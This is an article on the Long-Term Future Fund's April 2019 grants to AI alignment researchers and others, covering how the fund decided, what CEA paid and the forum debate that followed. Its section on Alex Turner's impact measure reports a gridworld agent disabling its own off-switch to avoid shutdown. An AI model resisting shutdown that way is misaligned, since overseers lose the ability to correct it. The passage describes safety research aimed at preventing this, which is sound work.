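# The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 grants to individual AI alignment researchers

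## The fund, the April 2019 round and how the grants were decided

The Long-Term Future Fund was a pooled charitable fund in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Donors gave to the fund without choosing the recipients. A small group of part-time fund members recommended grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, largely by reducing existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, held the money through a donation platform called EA Funds and had to approve each grant before paying it.

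In April 2019 the fund recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. Twenty were to named individuals, and half of those were for work on AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend) or on AI strategy and governance. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's five members, posted the list on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's public discussion site, as *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). He gave unusually long explanations for most of the grants, and a long argument followed in the comments. By August 2026 the fund's managers were winding it up, as they explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and a successor described in EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* had replaced it.

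### The fund under Nick Beckstead

EA Funds opened in February 2017. Nick Beckstead, a program officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a far larger grantmaker, was the sole manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund for the effective altruism community. In well over a year, the Long-Term Future Fund made one grant, of about $14,000, while its unspent balance passed $1 million. Evan Gaensbauer compiled these figures in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), where he also quoted an April 2018 update by Beckstead.

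Beckstead explained in his update that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals from small projects, such as one or two people working for a year or two, because he had no time to vet them. He worried less about wasting money than about doing harm, since a poorly vetted project might represent an important idea badly, or fail but linger, keeping a better project from taking its place. He expected to make grants about once a year, mostly to organisations he already knew. Gaensbauer pointed out that the fund's web page advertised a record of backing newer organisations, and urged donors to hold off donating until something changed. Beckstead replied that he could make most of the grants he wanted through Open Philanthropy, and agreed that a manager with more time would probably be preferable.

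Beckstead paid out the whole balance, $917,002, to four established organisations in August 2018. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists the amounts: $488,994 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does theoretical research on AI alignment; $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning; $162,537 to CEA; and $91,450 to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff numbers, with somewhat more for MIRI, and referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of each organisation. Eight months later, his successors recommended almost exactly the same total, divided among 23 recipients.

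### The new team

CEA announced those successors in the autumn of 2018, in *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*. Matt Fallshaw, a cofounder of the wallet company Bellroy who also worked part-time at MIRI, became chair. The other members were Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Habryka. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation. CEA hoped five people could spend more time than one on finding and vetting grants, draw on more personal networks, and publish fuller explanations. It regarded the change as a pilot, with rounds in November, February and June. It thought the most likely problem was that a team would be unable to agree or would develop bad group dynamics, so each fund's team would work out its own way of voting.

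Habryka worked on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, and on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post technical work. He had earlier worked at CEA. Because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, he was technically a CFAR employee, and he disclosed this when he recommended a grant to CFAR. He and the other members took no payment for their work on the fund.

The team's first round was small and hurried. According to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), more than 50 small projects applied during a very short window, and the members recommended $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 available. They saw promise in many applications that they had no time to evaluate, and estimated that they would have liked to give about $250,000 to the smaller projects alone. Four of the recipients received grants again in April 2019: MIRI, the alignment non-profit Ought, the software developer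 Ozzie Gooen, and Orpheus Lummis, who had co-organised an AI safety event in Montreal.

### The call, the donation and the applications

Habryka (2019) opened the next round in *EA Funds* on 17 January, with a deadline of 7 February. The EA Forum copy of the call, *EA Funds: Long-Term Future fund is open to applications until Feb. 7th*, listed about $400,000 in available funding and particularly invited applications from individuals and small teams who needed more than $10,000 but less than about $100,000. One example of a suitable project was a few months' work on an open problem in AI alignment, resulting in some blog posts. Beckstead had declined to look at this kind of proposal a year earlier.

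After applications had been open for about a month, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, which nearly tripled its budget. The members reopened applications for another two weeks. Almost 100 people and groups applied, and the members recommended grants to roughly one in four. The review lasted about a month and, by Habryka's estimate, took the members about 80 hours in total.

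The $10,000 floor came from the cost of handling a grant, whatever its size. Habryka made a rough calculation in the comments. He supposed that CEA used one and a half staff on this work, that each could have earned $150,000 elsewhere, and that 30% of a $60,000 CEA salary went in tax:

($150,000 + 0.3 × $60,000) × 1.5 = $252,000 a year

With fewer than 100 grants a year, that comes to between $2,000 and $3,000 a grant, though he guessed that one additional grant would cost only about half the average. This was his own number, not CEA's. Another commenter thought it wrong to count all of a forgone salary as a loss to good causes, and got $112,500 a year by adding a tenth of it to the CEA salary. On either figure, a $1,000 grant looks like poor value unless the project is exceptional. It is less clear whether $10,000 was the right minimum, and one reader argued for dropping the minimum and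 counting a fixed $2,000 cost against every application when assessing it.

### Scores, then budgets

Habryka also described in the comments how the team chose the grants. The members put every application into a spreadsheet where each member and each of the two advisers had a column for scores from −5 to +5. They scored mostly independently and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. Then they held several video meetings and went through every application that at least one person favoured. They also agreed on follow-ups, such as interviewing an applicant or contacting a reference, and discussed the results at the next meeting.

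Between the meetings, Habryka talked one to one with other members and with applicants. Some of the disagreements went beyond a single application, such as whether certain causes or approaches could work at all, or how much of the money should go to individuals. Members changed their scores considerably as a result. By the end, almost every grant the team went on to make had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

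Some members were unhappy with this method, and Habryka came to share their concern. He believed it gave the highest totals to grants that everyone thought were "vaguely a good idea" but nobody was necessarily excited about. For example, an application that five members each rate +1 gets the same total as one that a single member rates +5 and the other four rate zero. A fund that practises hits-based giving, accepting many failures in the hope of a few great successes, has reason to prefer the second application.

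In the second half of the review, the team therefore tried a different spreadsheet. Each member proposed how to spend 15% of the total budget and how to spend 45% of it. Grants on a member's 15% list went through mostly at that member's discretion, unless another member vetoed them. The team then added grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out. Habryka did not explain how the team ordered the entries on those lists.

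This shifted a good deal of power from the group to its individual members. The five members' 15% shares added up to three-quarters of the budget, so most of the money could go to grants that one member believed in and no other member strongly opposed. The team recommended $923,150 in total, and 15% of that is about $138,000, enough for four grants of $30,000, the most common amount.

The two methods produced nearly the same grants. The budget method added one grant and dropped another, and the team adopted its result. This doesn't show that the choice of method hardly matters, because the same people filled in both spreadsheets and had spent weeks persuading one another before they got to the budget lists. A fair comparison would need two groups, or at least budget lists drawn up before the discussions.

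Habryka gave several common reasons for rejecting applications. Some plans seemed good, but he did not have enough time to assess the applicant, a constraint that readers later criticised. Other applicants had overlooked ways their project could do harm, had only a tenuous connection to effective altruism, or had written a proposal he could not understand. Often he expected the plan to fail because the applicant was attempting something very ambitious with very few resources or had not done good enough work before. The members were also limited to the applications they received. Habryka wrote in EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), the report on the following round, that many of the grants in both rounds fell short of projects he could imagine, and that he had often backed a project because it was among the few available of a kind he thought important.

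### The 23 recommendations

The member most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote its explanation, if they had time. Habryka wrote fifteen, Wage four, Zhu three, Toner one and Fallshaw none. Habryka's explanations covered $649,000, about 70% of the money.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Write-up |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | PhD research on limiting an AI agent's side effects | Habryka |
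| David Girardo | $30,000 | Independent alignment research | Zhu |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | $30,000 | Independent alignment research drawing on biology | Zhu |
| Anand Srinivasan | $30,000 | Independent research on what AI systems can represent | Zhu |
| Orpheus Lummis | $10,000 | Self-study in machine learning and AI safety | Habryka |
| Tegan McCaslin | $30,000 | Independent research on AI forecasting and strategy | Habryka |
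| Robert Miles | $39,000 | Videos on AI alignment | Habryka |
| Johannes Heidecke | $25,000 | AI Safety Camp, for aspiring researchers | Habryka |
| Shahar Avin | $40,000 | AI strategy role-play and research help | Wage |
| Alex Lintz | $17,900 | Careers workshop on AI governance | Toner |
| Anthony Aguirre ($70,000), Ozzie Gooen ($70,000), Jacob L. ($27,000) | $167,000 | Forecasting platforms | Habryka |
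| Vyacheslav Matyuhin ($50,000), Eli Tyre ($30,000), Mikhail Yagudin ($28,000), Connor Flexman ($20,000), Lauren Lee ($20,000) | $148,000 | Rationality, community and general research projects | Habryka |
| Lucius Caviola ($50,000), Tessa Alexanian ($26,250) | $76,250 | Psychology research; a biosecurity summit | Wage |
| CFAR ($150,000), MIRI ($50,000) | $200,000 | Unrestricted | Habryka |
| Ought | $50,000 | Unrestricted | Wage |
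| **Total** | **$923,150** | | |

The ten people at the top of the table account for $281,900, a little under a third of the total. Including MIRI and Ought, which also worked on alignment, raises the share to about 41%. "Individual" only loosely describes some of the twenty people. Aguirre's grant was for the prediction site Metaculus, Heidecke's was for a camp run by a team of organisers, and Matyuhin's was for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow.

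Habryka warned in the comments that his write-ups summarized his own perspective and that he had only one vote of five. He aimed to give the reasons that had moved him, including his doubts, even when he knew of an argument that would be easier to defend in public. In EA Funds' August report, he credited Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong, with helping him write. The two discussed the grants at length, divided them up, drafted separately, and revised the drafts until they matched Habryka's thinking.

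### What CEA paid

The grants listed in the Forum post were only recommendations. CEA still had to check that each grant fitted its charitable objectives and that it could make the payment. Habryka guessed that one or two grants would be logistically impossible.

CEA paid 21 of the 23 recommended grants. The official record, EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), lists a total of $875,150, which is $48,000 less than the team had recommended. The two unpaid grants were Lauren Lee's $20,000 and Mikhail Yagudin's $28,000. The record also lists 21 March as the payout date, although the April post still described every grant as awaiting CEA's checks.

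Yagudin had asked for money to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction about scientific reasoning, to participants in two mathematical olympiads. A private donor funded the project while CEA was still deciding, and CEA never ruled on the request.

Lee's grant was for work on preventing burnout and raising productivity among people working on existential risk and in effective altruism. CEA turned it down because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. Lee submitted a revised version in the next round, and the fund's members recommended it again. This time CEA refused because it judged the grant to be outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor who knew of the application paid for it. CEA could therefore overrule the members on what the fund was for as well as on whether a payment was lawful.

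Grants to individuals remained awkward for CEA. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which a fund member wrote when the managers closed the fund, lists them among the legally complex grants that had taken up disproportionate time. The member also admitted to gradually narrowing which grants they would consider, to suit CEA's operations.

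## What the researchers proposed and why the fund backed them

Habryka explained in *Long-Term Future Fund* why he published his actual reasons for making the grants. Funders in effective altruism tended to give little feedback, even to the people they paid, and he hoped that seeing how he thought would help readers understand his future decisions. He apologised in advance that some of the explanations would be hard to follow. He also didn't want recipients to treat his hopes for a grant as instructions. They had to spend the money on the project they had applied for "in some fashion", within CEA's legal requirements, and the rest was up to them.

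The fund often made grants mainly for reasons other than the proposal. Habryka backed Alex Turner largely because of how Turner worked, Tegan McCaslin because she needed time, and Jacob Lagerros because other funders had already looked into his project.

### Alex Turner's way of working

Turner was a third-year PhD student in computer science who supported himself with a teaching assistantship. He asked for funding for one or more terms so that he could spend more time on alignment, and received $30,000. Besides producing material for his thesis, he wanted to think about mild optimisation and corrigibility, two topics from MIRI's research agenda. Mild optimisation means getting an AI system to pursue a goal without taking it to extremes. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down, even though it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off.

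The summer before, he had designed an impact measure, a formula for how much an agent's actions change its environment. He illustrated the problem with a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The aim was to find a formula that would make such a system stop after a few thousand.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) sets out Turner's answer, Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP). The paper starts from the fact that designers often give an agent a slightly wrong goal and correct it later, by which time the agent may have done something irreversible. Such accidents tend to get in the way of many goals at once. Paint spilt on a factory floor, for example, hinders every task that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue a range of other goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue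 the right one, even if nobody has yet specified it.

The method gives the agent a set of extra goals, called auxiliary reward functions, and charges it for changing how well it could achieve them:

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here s is the agent's current situation, a is the action it is considering, and ∅ is doing nothing. R is the reward for the agent's actual task. Q₁(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect on the first of n auxiliary goals if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. The scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and the designer chooses the number λ to make the agent more or less cautious.

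Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and λ is 0.67, the default in the paper. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, would cut the values to 4 and 5. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16, so the agent loses 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29. A step around the crate might change the values only to 9.8 and 6.1, in which case the agent loses about 0.01. If the reward for the task is 1 either way, the agent goes around the crate, even if the detour takes several steps.

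The second value in that detour went up, and the agent still incurred a penalty. Turner and his coauthors penalized gains as well as losses because of corrigibility. An agent about to be switched off can gain a great deal of ability by preventing the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

They tested the method in five gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. In each, the agent could cause a particular side effect, such as trapping a crate, bumping into a person or disabling its own off-switch. The auxiliary goals were random. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world got the best result in all five, while an ordinary reinforcement learner did so in two. Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach, did so in three, though Turner and colleagues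 expected it to pass all five with their design choices. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, though one might expect to need an enormous number.

A simpler version of AUP, which learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead, disabled the off-switch. The reason is easiest to see with a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. In the paper, a reward one step later counts 0.996 times as much, so staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent does nothing this step, it can still disable the switch on the next one, which is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it now is the difference, 1, which becomes about 0.003 after dividing by the scale and multiplying by λ. Comparing with an actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 250 before scaling. Reaching its main goal still gave the agent 1 − 0.67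 = 0.33, far more than the penalty for disabling the switch.

Habryka was enthusiastic about how Turner had entered the field and wanted many more people to do the same. Turner had read and reviewed many mathematics textbooks on LessWrong and asked readers what to study. He had started on open problems long before finishing the background reading that people usually recommend, and he published his ideas early enough for others to criticise them. He had quickly made new contributions on impact measures and had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team.

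His inside view, though, was that impact measures were "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and various other researchers had told him the same. He asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of the research direction.

Habryka decided to recommend the grant because other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's work. Without their enthusiasm, he thought, he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large, and he would have worried that the work might draw attention away from better approaches and bring somewhat dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He explained that he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view in this case. The write-up is slightly odd because it mostly praises Turner's habits, which by Habryka's own account were not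 enough to secure a grant of this size. Readers can judge those habits from Turner's posts, but they can't evaluate the other researchers' approval because Habryka did not name them or give their reasons.

Habryka did not set out the case against impact measures either, so Turner asked for it. He quoted the write-up in a LessWrong question, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, and spent five minutes listing reasons of his own. A solution probably wouldn't show anyone how to give an AI system good values. Developers in a hurry would be tempted to drop a safety measure that took up computing time. If the plan was to use low-impact systems to reach a stable future, the first developer to loosen the limit on impact too far could ruin it for everybody. Turner also quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected the world to gradually go wrong over months or years as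 people stopped understanding what was happening. It is hard to say what "low impact" would mean in that situation.

The replies in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* mostly concerned what would happen outside toy environments. One researcher pointed out that in the real world, random auxiliary goals would mostly be about things like the positions of air molecules. Almost every action also has large effects that nobody can predict, since even taking a different route to work may change which people are born. Designers could pick auxiliary goals that people care about, but this brings back part of the problem of teaching a machine human values. The same researcher thought this would still be easier than solving the whole problem, and suggested trying impact measures on Atari games to find out. Another reply quoted Rohin Shah, author of the Alignment Newsletter, who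 doubted that a measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the AI system useful.

None of this contradicts the gridworld results, but it makes them weaker evidence. A gridworld has no air molecules, and five random goals may have been enough partly because it contained so few things a goal could be about. Turner kept the approach, and his later work *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the AUP paper.

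Habryka's case for Eli Tyre, who received $30,000, depended even more on the person. Tyre had done many useful jobs that were so small that nobody had arranged to pay for them. He had run workshops on reasoning techniques, advised newcomers, looked into birth order among mathematicians, and helped alignment researchers talk through their disagreements. Habryka particularly mentioned a three-day conversation that Tyre had facilitated between Eric Drexler and Scott Garrabrant. Tyre pointed out in the comments that three other people had facilitated it with him, and Habryka corrected the post. The money was for contractors and other expenses, so that Tyre could do more of this work. Habryka thought Tyre had "exceptional judgment" and recorded no doubts about the grant.

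### Runway for Tegan McCaslin and Orpheus Lummis

McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, and was looking for work as a researcher. Her application for $30,000 listed several possible projects. She could study whether progress in AI capabilities follows the course of biological evolution, how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence, and how AI systems compare with insects. Evolution interests forecasters because it is the one process known to have produced intelligence, so the computation it used gives a rough idea of how much a blind search might need. She also proposed to examine whether long-range forecasting is feasible and to collect opinions on AI timelines from people other than three well-known researchers.

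She had not yet chosen among these ideas. She planned to spend a few hours testing each, then choose based on importance, tractability and neglectedness. She also expected her choice to depend on which senior researchers she ended up working with. She argued for the whole area on the grounds that very few people worked full-time on AI strategy questions with no immediate bearing on policy.

Habryka also supported the grant because it would provide financial runway. Organisations working on existential risk had long been short of money and had paid low salaries, so people who left a job that hadn't worked out often had few savings. They had to take whatever brought in money soonest, instead of learning from what had gone wrong and trying out other organisations. He also cited the startup investor Y Combinator's advice that moving someone who has already shown skill and earned trust is easier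 than finding someone new. He thought an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to get to know the community and earn its trust.

He had read a little of McCaslin's research and found it promising, thorough and detailed, but he said he did not base his recommendation on that reading. If she applied again in six months to continue solo research, he would want to spend much more time reading her work and talking to her, to understand how she had chosen her questions and how they related to forecasting AI progress.

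That is a reasonable case for helping someone between jobs, but it offers little evidence about whether evolution is a good guide to AI. The same argument would have justified funding almost any capable person who had just left an organisation in the field, whatever they wanted to study, but not an equally capable stranger.

The $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis also paid for time, which Lummis would use to study independently before a PhD in machine learning. Lummis planned to work through two standard textbooks, write well-known reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch, read the alignment literature, and join a safety reading group at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. Lummis would also build a public index of AI safety papers and a tool for deciding which Wikipedia articles most need work, though the Wikipedia tool had no obvious connection to safety.

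Habryka was probably less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended. He didn't know Lummis well and had not looked closely at the positive reviews he had received. He wrote that he would have talked to Lummis if he'd had slightly more time. He backed the grant partly because he worried that students on a conventional academic path might go straight into making AI systems more capable, which he thought did harm on balance. Some months of reading might lead them to consider safety first. He also wanted someone in Montreal who could both organise events and understand the technical work. He was comfortable checking this grant less because it was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much damage.

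### Jacob Lagerros and other people's checks

Lagerros, whom the fund listed as "Jacob L.", wanted to build a private forecasting platform where researchers in AI safety and policy could post questions. The forecasters answering them would be as good as superforecasters, people with unusually accurate prediction records. He hoped to recruit aspiring effective altruists whose time was less in demand than the researchers' but who were very well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

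EA Grants, a separate CEA programme, had already given him a half-time salary for the project, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) had given him a grant for direct expenses. He then left a master's degree to work on it full-time, and ran into logistical problems with other grantmakers in the process. The $27,000 was for food, board, travel and runway over roughly a year.

Habryka agreed because he liked forecasting platforms in general, he had seen Lagerros's essays and the conference Lagerros had helped run in Oxford, and BERI and a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) both recommended funding the project. He had not assessed the grant in detail, since FHI and BERI had already done so and Lagerros was applying only because of the logistical problems.

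Relying on FHI and BERI saved time in a round with little to spare, and it may well have been the right decision, since they presumably knew the project better than Habryka could have in a month. But Habryka did not report what either had checked, and the earlier money had gone towards part-time work and expenses. Supporting someone full-time who has just left a degree is a larger commitment, and the person has more to lose if it fails.

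The write-up also omits the main risk of such a project, although Habryka described it at length under Ozzie Gooen's grant. Forecasting tools often fail because hardly anyone uses them. PredictionBook, built by a team under Habryka's fellow fund member Matt Fallshaw, had struggled to attract users, and so had Gooen's Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities that Habryka considered very well made. Lagerros needed to attract both researchers to ask questions and forecasters to answer them.

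Habryka again relied on someone else's opinion in recommending $20,000 for Connor Flexman. John Salvatier was developing ways for experts in one field to pass on their skills to experts in another, and had asked for money to hire Flexman. Habryka preferred to fund Flexman directly, so that Flexman could move to other research, such as a study of historical social movements, if this work didn't suit him. Habryka thought Flexman could become a strong generalist researcher, but had not seen "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" of good judgement and competence. He also disclosed a personal connection and recommended the grant with more hesitation than most.

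Fund member Matt Wage explained the $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin in two sentences. Avin planned to hire a research assistant and cover other costs of his work, which included exercises in which participants role-play AI strategy scenarios. Wage thought well of Avin's past work, and several people the fund trusted had recommended him.

Habryka recommended only $50,000 for MIRI because it already had solid funding, though he thought it one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future and trusted its decisions even where he couldn't follow them. He was not sure this was right, because if a few organisations do most of the good, funding the best ones may still be the best use of money long after their immediate needs are met.

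### Alex Zhu's three grants

Zhu recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. All three were doing deconfusion research, that is, trying to make vague concepts in AI safety precise enough to reason about.

Kunapuli looked to biology for help with two such concepts. Safe exploration means letting a system try new things without doing serious harm, and robustness to distributional shift means coping with conditions unlike those the system was trained on. Living things seem to manage both. Most mutations destroy neither the organism nor the ecosystem around it, even though genomes and ecosystems are so intricate that one might expect any change to break them. Kunapuli wanted to understand why. He had spent a summer at the New England Complex Systems Institute and six months running an AI hardware startup, which he left because he thought safety was more urgent.

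Srinivasan wanted to prove what an AI system can and cannot represent, given its design and training. Zhu's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can only "have thoughts" about board patterns and future moves, so it cannot represent a plan for taking over the world. People already rely on intuitions of this kind when they call a system safe. A proof would be far better, because the intuitions can be wrong and developers racing each other have a motive to believe them. However, AlphaGo is a favourable example because everything it deals with is on the board. A system that handles ordinary language would be much harder to confine in this way.

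Girardo's project is the hardest to understand. Zhu described it as a search for the "ontological primitives for representing hierarchical abstractions", which roughly means the building blocks a mind could use to construct concepts out of simpler ones. Girardo drew on several branches of mathematics and on theoretical neuroscience. Zhu did not explain how the results would make an AI system safer.

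He gave nearly the same reasons for each grant. He found the research directions promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with the person. For Girardo, he also cited a recommendation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher at MIRI. He recorded no doubts about any of the three, including Srinivasan, with whom he had previously founded a company. Habryka spent several paragraphs weighing the arguments for and against Turner's grant, which was the same size as each of these.

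Zhu promised that researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of the work. This is more than Habryka arranged for most of his own grants, and MIRI was a sensible choice for such abstract research. But Zhu gave no date or standard for the assessment, so a donor reading in April 2019 could not have known what would count as success.

### Bringing people into the field

Three more grants were meant to draw in newcomers. Alex Lintz and collaborators from a Zurich group received $17,900 for a two-day workshop on careers in AI governance. Helen Toner, a fund member, agreed with them that the area was immature and hard to enter, and she thought their plan was a promising way to help.

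Robert Miles asked for $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. He wanted technically minded young people to see it as a real field with jobs and hard, fascinating open problems. He also wanted to give researchers something to share in place of papers that nobody would read, and to push himself to study the papers and eventually do technical research. Habryka knew of nobody else working on the long-term future who had put serious effort into getting good at video. Miles's own videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for the channel Computerphile often passed 100,000.

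Habryka cared more about Miles's approach than about the numbers. Miles presented alignment as a technical problem and stayed away from politics. He put accuracy ahead of the size of his audience and asked researchers which ideas needed a better explanation. Habryka's one reservation was about a possible partnership with RAISE, another AI safety project, which Miles had applied to make videos for in the previous round. Habryka was sceptical of what RAISE was trying to build. He thought Miles should concentrate on his own videos and on helping other organisations, but left the choice to him.

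Habryka had more doubts about the $25,000 for AI Safety Camp, which Johannes Heidecke requested on behalf of its organisers. Participants worked in groups on a narrow research question, online for several weeks and then in person for nine days. Experienced researchers helped shape the questions, so the camp could use their knowledge without asking them to supervise every student. The organisers had run two camps and were preparing a third near Madrid.

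Past participants had told Habryka broadly good things, and he thought Europe had too few openings for people who wanted to work on alignment. But he could not say whether he had seen significant results from earlier camps. The shortage also made the grant riskier, because the camp might become the main place for alignment work in Europe, and a poor camp could then hold the field back for years. Reviews of earlier camps suggested that personal conflicts had affected many participants, and he thought a more serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do real harm. Nicole Ross, who worked on CEA's EA Grants and had considered funding the camp herself, added that very talented people might come away with a low opinion of the whole field if the other participants were much weaker.

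Habryka still called the camp a good bet because it cost little compared with the benefits he expected. He wanted to talk with the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal.

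## The objections to the grants and the fund's replies

Habryka's post of 23 April 2019 drew 242 comments, according to the EA Forum archive. Many readers praised him for explaining so much, and one who disagreed with some of the decisions still thought significantly better of the fund afterwards. Critics asked whether outsiders could check his reasons, whether the fund favoured people its members knew, and whether some of the grants belonged in a fund for the long-term future.

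### Reasons that outsiders can check

The longest dispute was over the $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Mikhail Yagudin wanted to give to about 650 olympiad participants. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, Habryka argued mainly from experience, writing that many of the community's top people, including some of the grantees and fund members, had come to it through the book. He thought the story taught scientific reasoning unusually well because the reader follows characters as they form hypotheses and drop those that fail. He also argued that olympiad competitors were very able and young enough to change their plans. He considered the team the grant's weakest point because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, though Yagudin was working with people who had run similar projects.

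A commenter whom others addressed as Morgan objected that effective altruism promises evidence and careful analysis, and that this grant had neither. Morgan argued that if the fund wanted to interest the students in effective altruism, several books on the subject cost much less than $43 a set, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. Morgan also argued that olympiad winners needed help with reasoning less than almost anyone, if that was the grant's aim, and that it was misleading to recommend EA Funds to newcomers as the standard way to give effectively while the fund made grants this speculative.

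Yagudin replied that $43 was the most a set of four hardback volumes, about 2,000 pages in all, would cost. The organisers were willing to hand them out partly because they had read the book themselves, and he doubted they would accept the alternatives as prizes. Habryka thought it would be wrong to recruit school students into a movement anyway, and preferred to help them think better. Ben Pace answered the point about reasoning by writing that many of his fellow students at Oxford could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done.

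Habryka said that grantmakers should fund whatever they think will be most effective, even if some of their evidence is hard to convey, and then work hard to explain what they can and look for counterarguments. He noted that the fund's web page already listed its interest in early-stage, unproven projects as the first reason someone might not want to donate, and he offered to propose clearer wording.

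That is a sensible rule for a fund that backs new projects, since a funder that must convince strangers first will miss many of them. But it doesn't do much to justify the book grant, where the missing evidence would have been easy to convey. Habryka knew of people who had read the book and joined the community, but he didn't know how many of its readers, hundreds of thousands by his own account, had done nothing. Another commenter cited research showing that gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as PhD graduates of the top ten American mathematics programmes. This supports the choice of recipients, although most participants don't win gold, but it doesn't show whether the book would affect them. An easy way to start measuring that would have been to count how many later applied to the summer programmes advertised in an accompanying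 pamphlet.

When readers suggested a booklet of the first chapters instead, Habryka guessed that a good first impression on a top competitor was worth at least $50, and that the full set cost about $30 more than a booklet. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, and thought perhaps one of them would have read the book if he had given them only a link or the opening chapters.

Some of the argument was about how odd the grant looked. One commenter thought a funder should be very sure of its inside view before making a grant that seems absurd from outside. Habryka replied that oddness is a poor predictor of impact in either direction, but strongly affects whether a project can get money from any major funder in effective altruism. The commenter answered that a sense of oddness protects people from cults and other bad ideas they can't quite argue against. Another reader wanted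 the fund to make such grants in private or not at all.

### Acquaintance and the cost of vetting strangers

The write-ups disclosed that Zhu was a former business partner of Anand Srinivasan, that CFAR formally employed Habryka, and that Connor Flexman lived in the same group house as Habryka, the main person behind Flexman's grant.

Habryka thought his tie to CFAR made little difference, beyond making him slightly more reluctant to criticise individuals who worked a floor away. His write-up is one of the most critical. All of CFAR's founding staff had left or, in one case, apparently stepped back, and the remaining staff seemed to have little enthusiasm for the introductory workshops, which he valued most. He recommended the grant because CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser while it investigated its own mistakes, and it might have to lay off staff without the money. Asked why he hadn't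 attached conditions, he replied that conditions encourage organisations to do the minimum and make it harder for them to be open with their funders.

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers discount a recommendation, but it doesn't remove the bias. Members abstained from scoring applications where they had a conflict, yet Flexman's grant still depended mainly on his housemate's recommendation, and the 15% lists gave a single supporter even more weight.

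Habryka admitted that he had rejected some good plans because he lacked the time to assess the applicant. A commenter then made a broader complaint, saying they wanted a fund where knowing a grantmaker was not "a key part of getting a grant". Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with the grantees in about 6 of the 14 grants he had written up (he had actually written up 15). He said he could also judge people by their online posts or by a referral, citing an applicant recommended by the economist Tyler Cowen, with whom he had exchanged emails only once. A reader worried that the fund's members moved in the same circles. Habryka replied that CEA had chosen them for their separate networks and that only he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area.

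This answers only part of the complaint. Applicants the fund's members didn't know could get a grant if someone the members trusted vouched for them, or if their posts on LessWrong or the EA Forum had made a good impression. Those with neither had much poorer chances, however good their plans were.

Habryka estimated what it would take to change this. For an applicant about whom the members knew nothing beyond the application, he would need at least 5 more hours, and often 10, for interviews, references and analysis. Without that work, he expected the average grant to do more harm than good. He put the total for the round's 100 or so applications at 250 to 500 hours, and then suggested that the members could halve the work by rejecting about 50 applications early. His total already seems to include that saving:

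100 applications × 5 to 10 hours = 500 to 1,000 hours

50 applications × 5 to 10 hours = 250 to 500 hours

A full-time month is about 170 hours, so the lower total would have taken one and a half to three people working full-time for the month of the review, and Habryka's final figure was about two.

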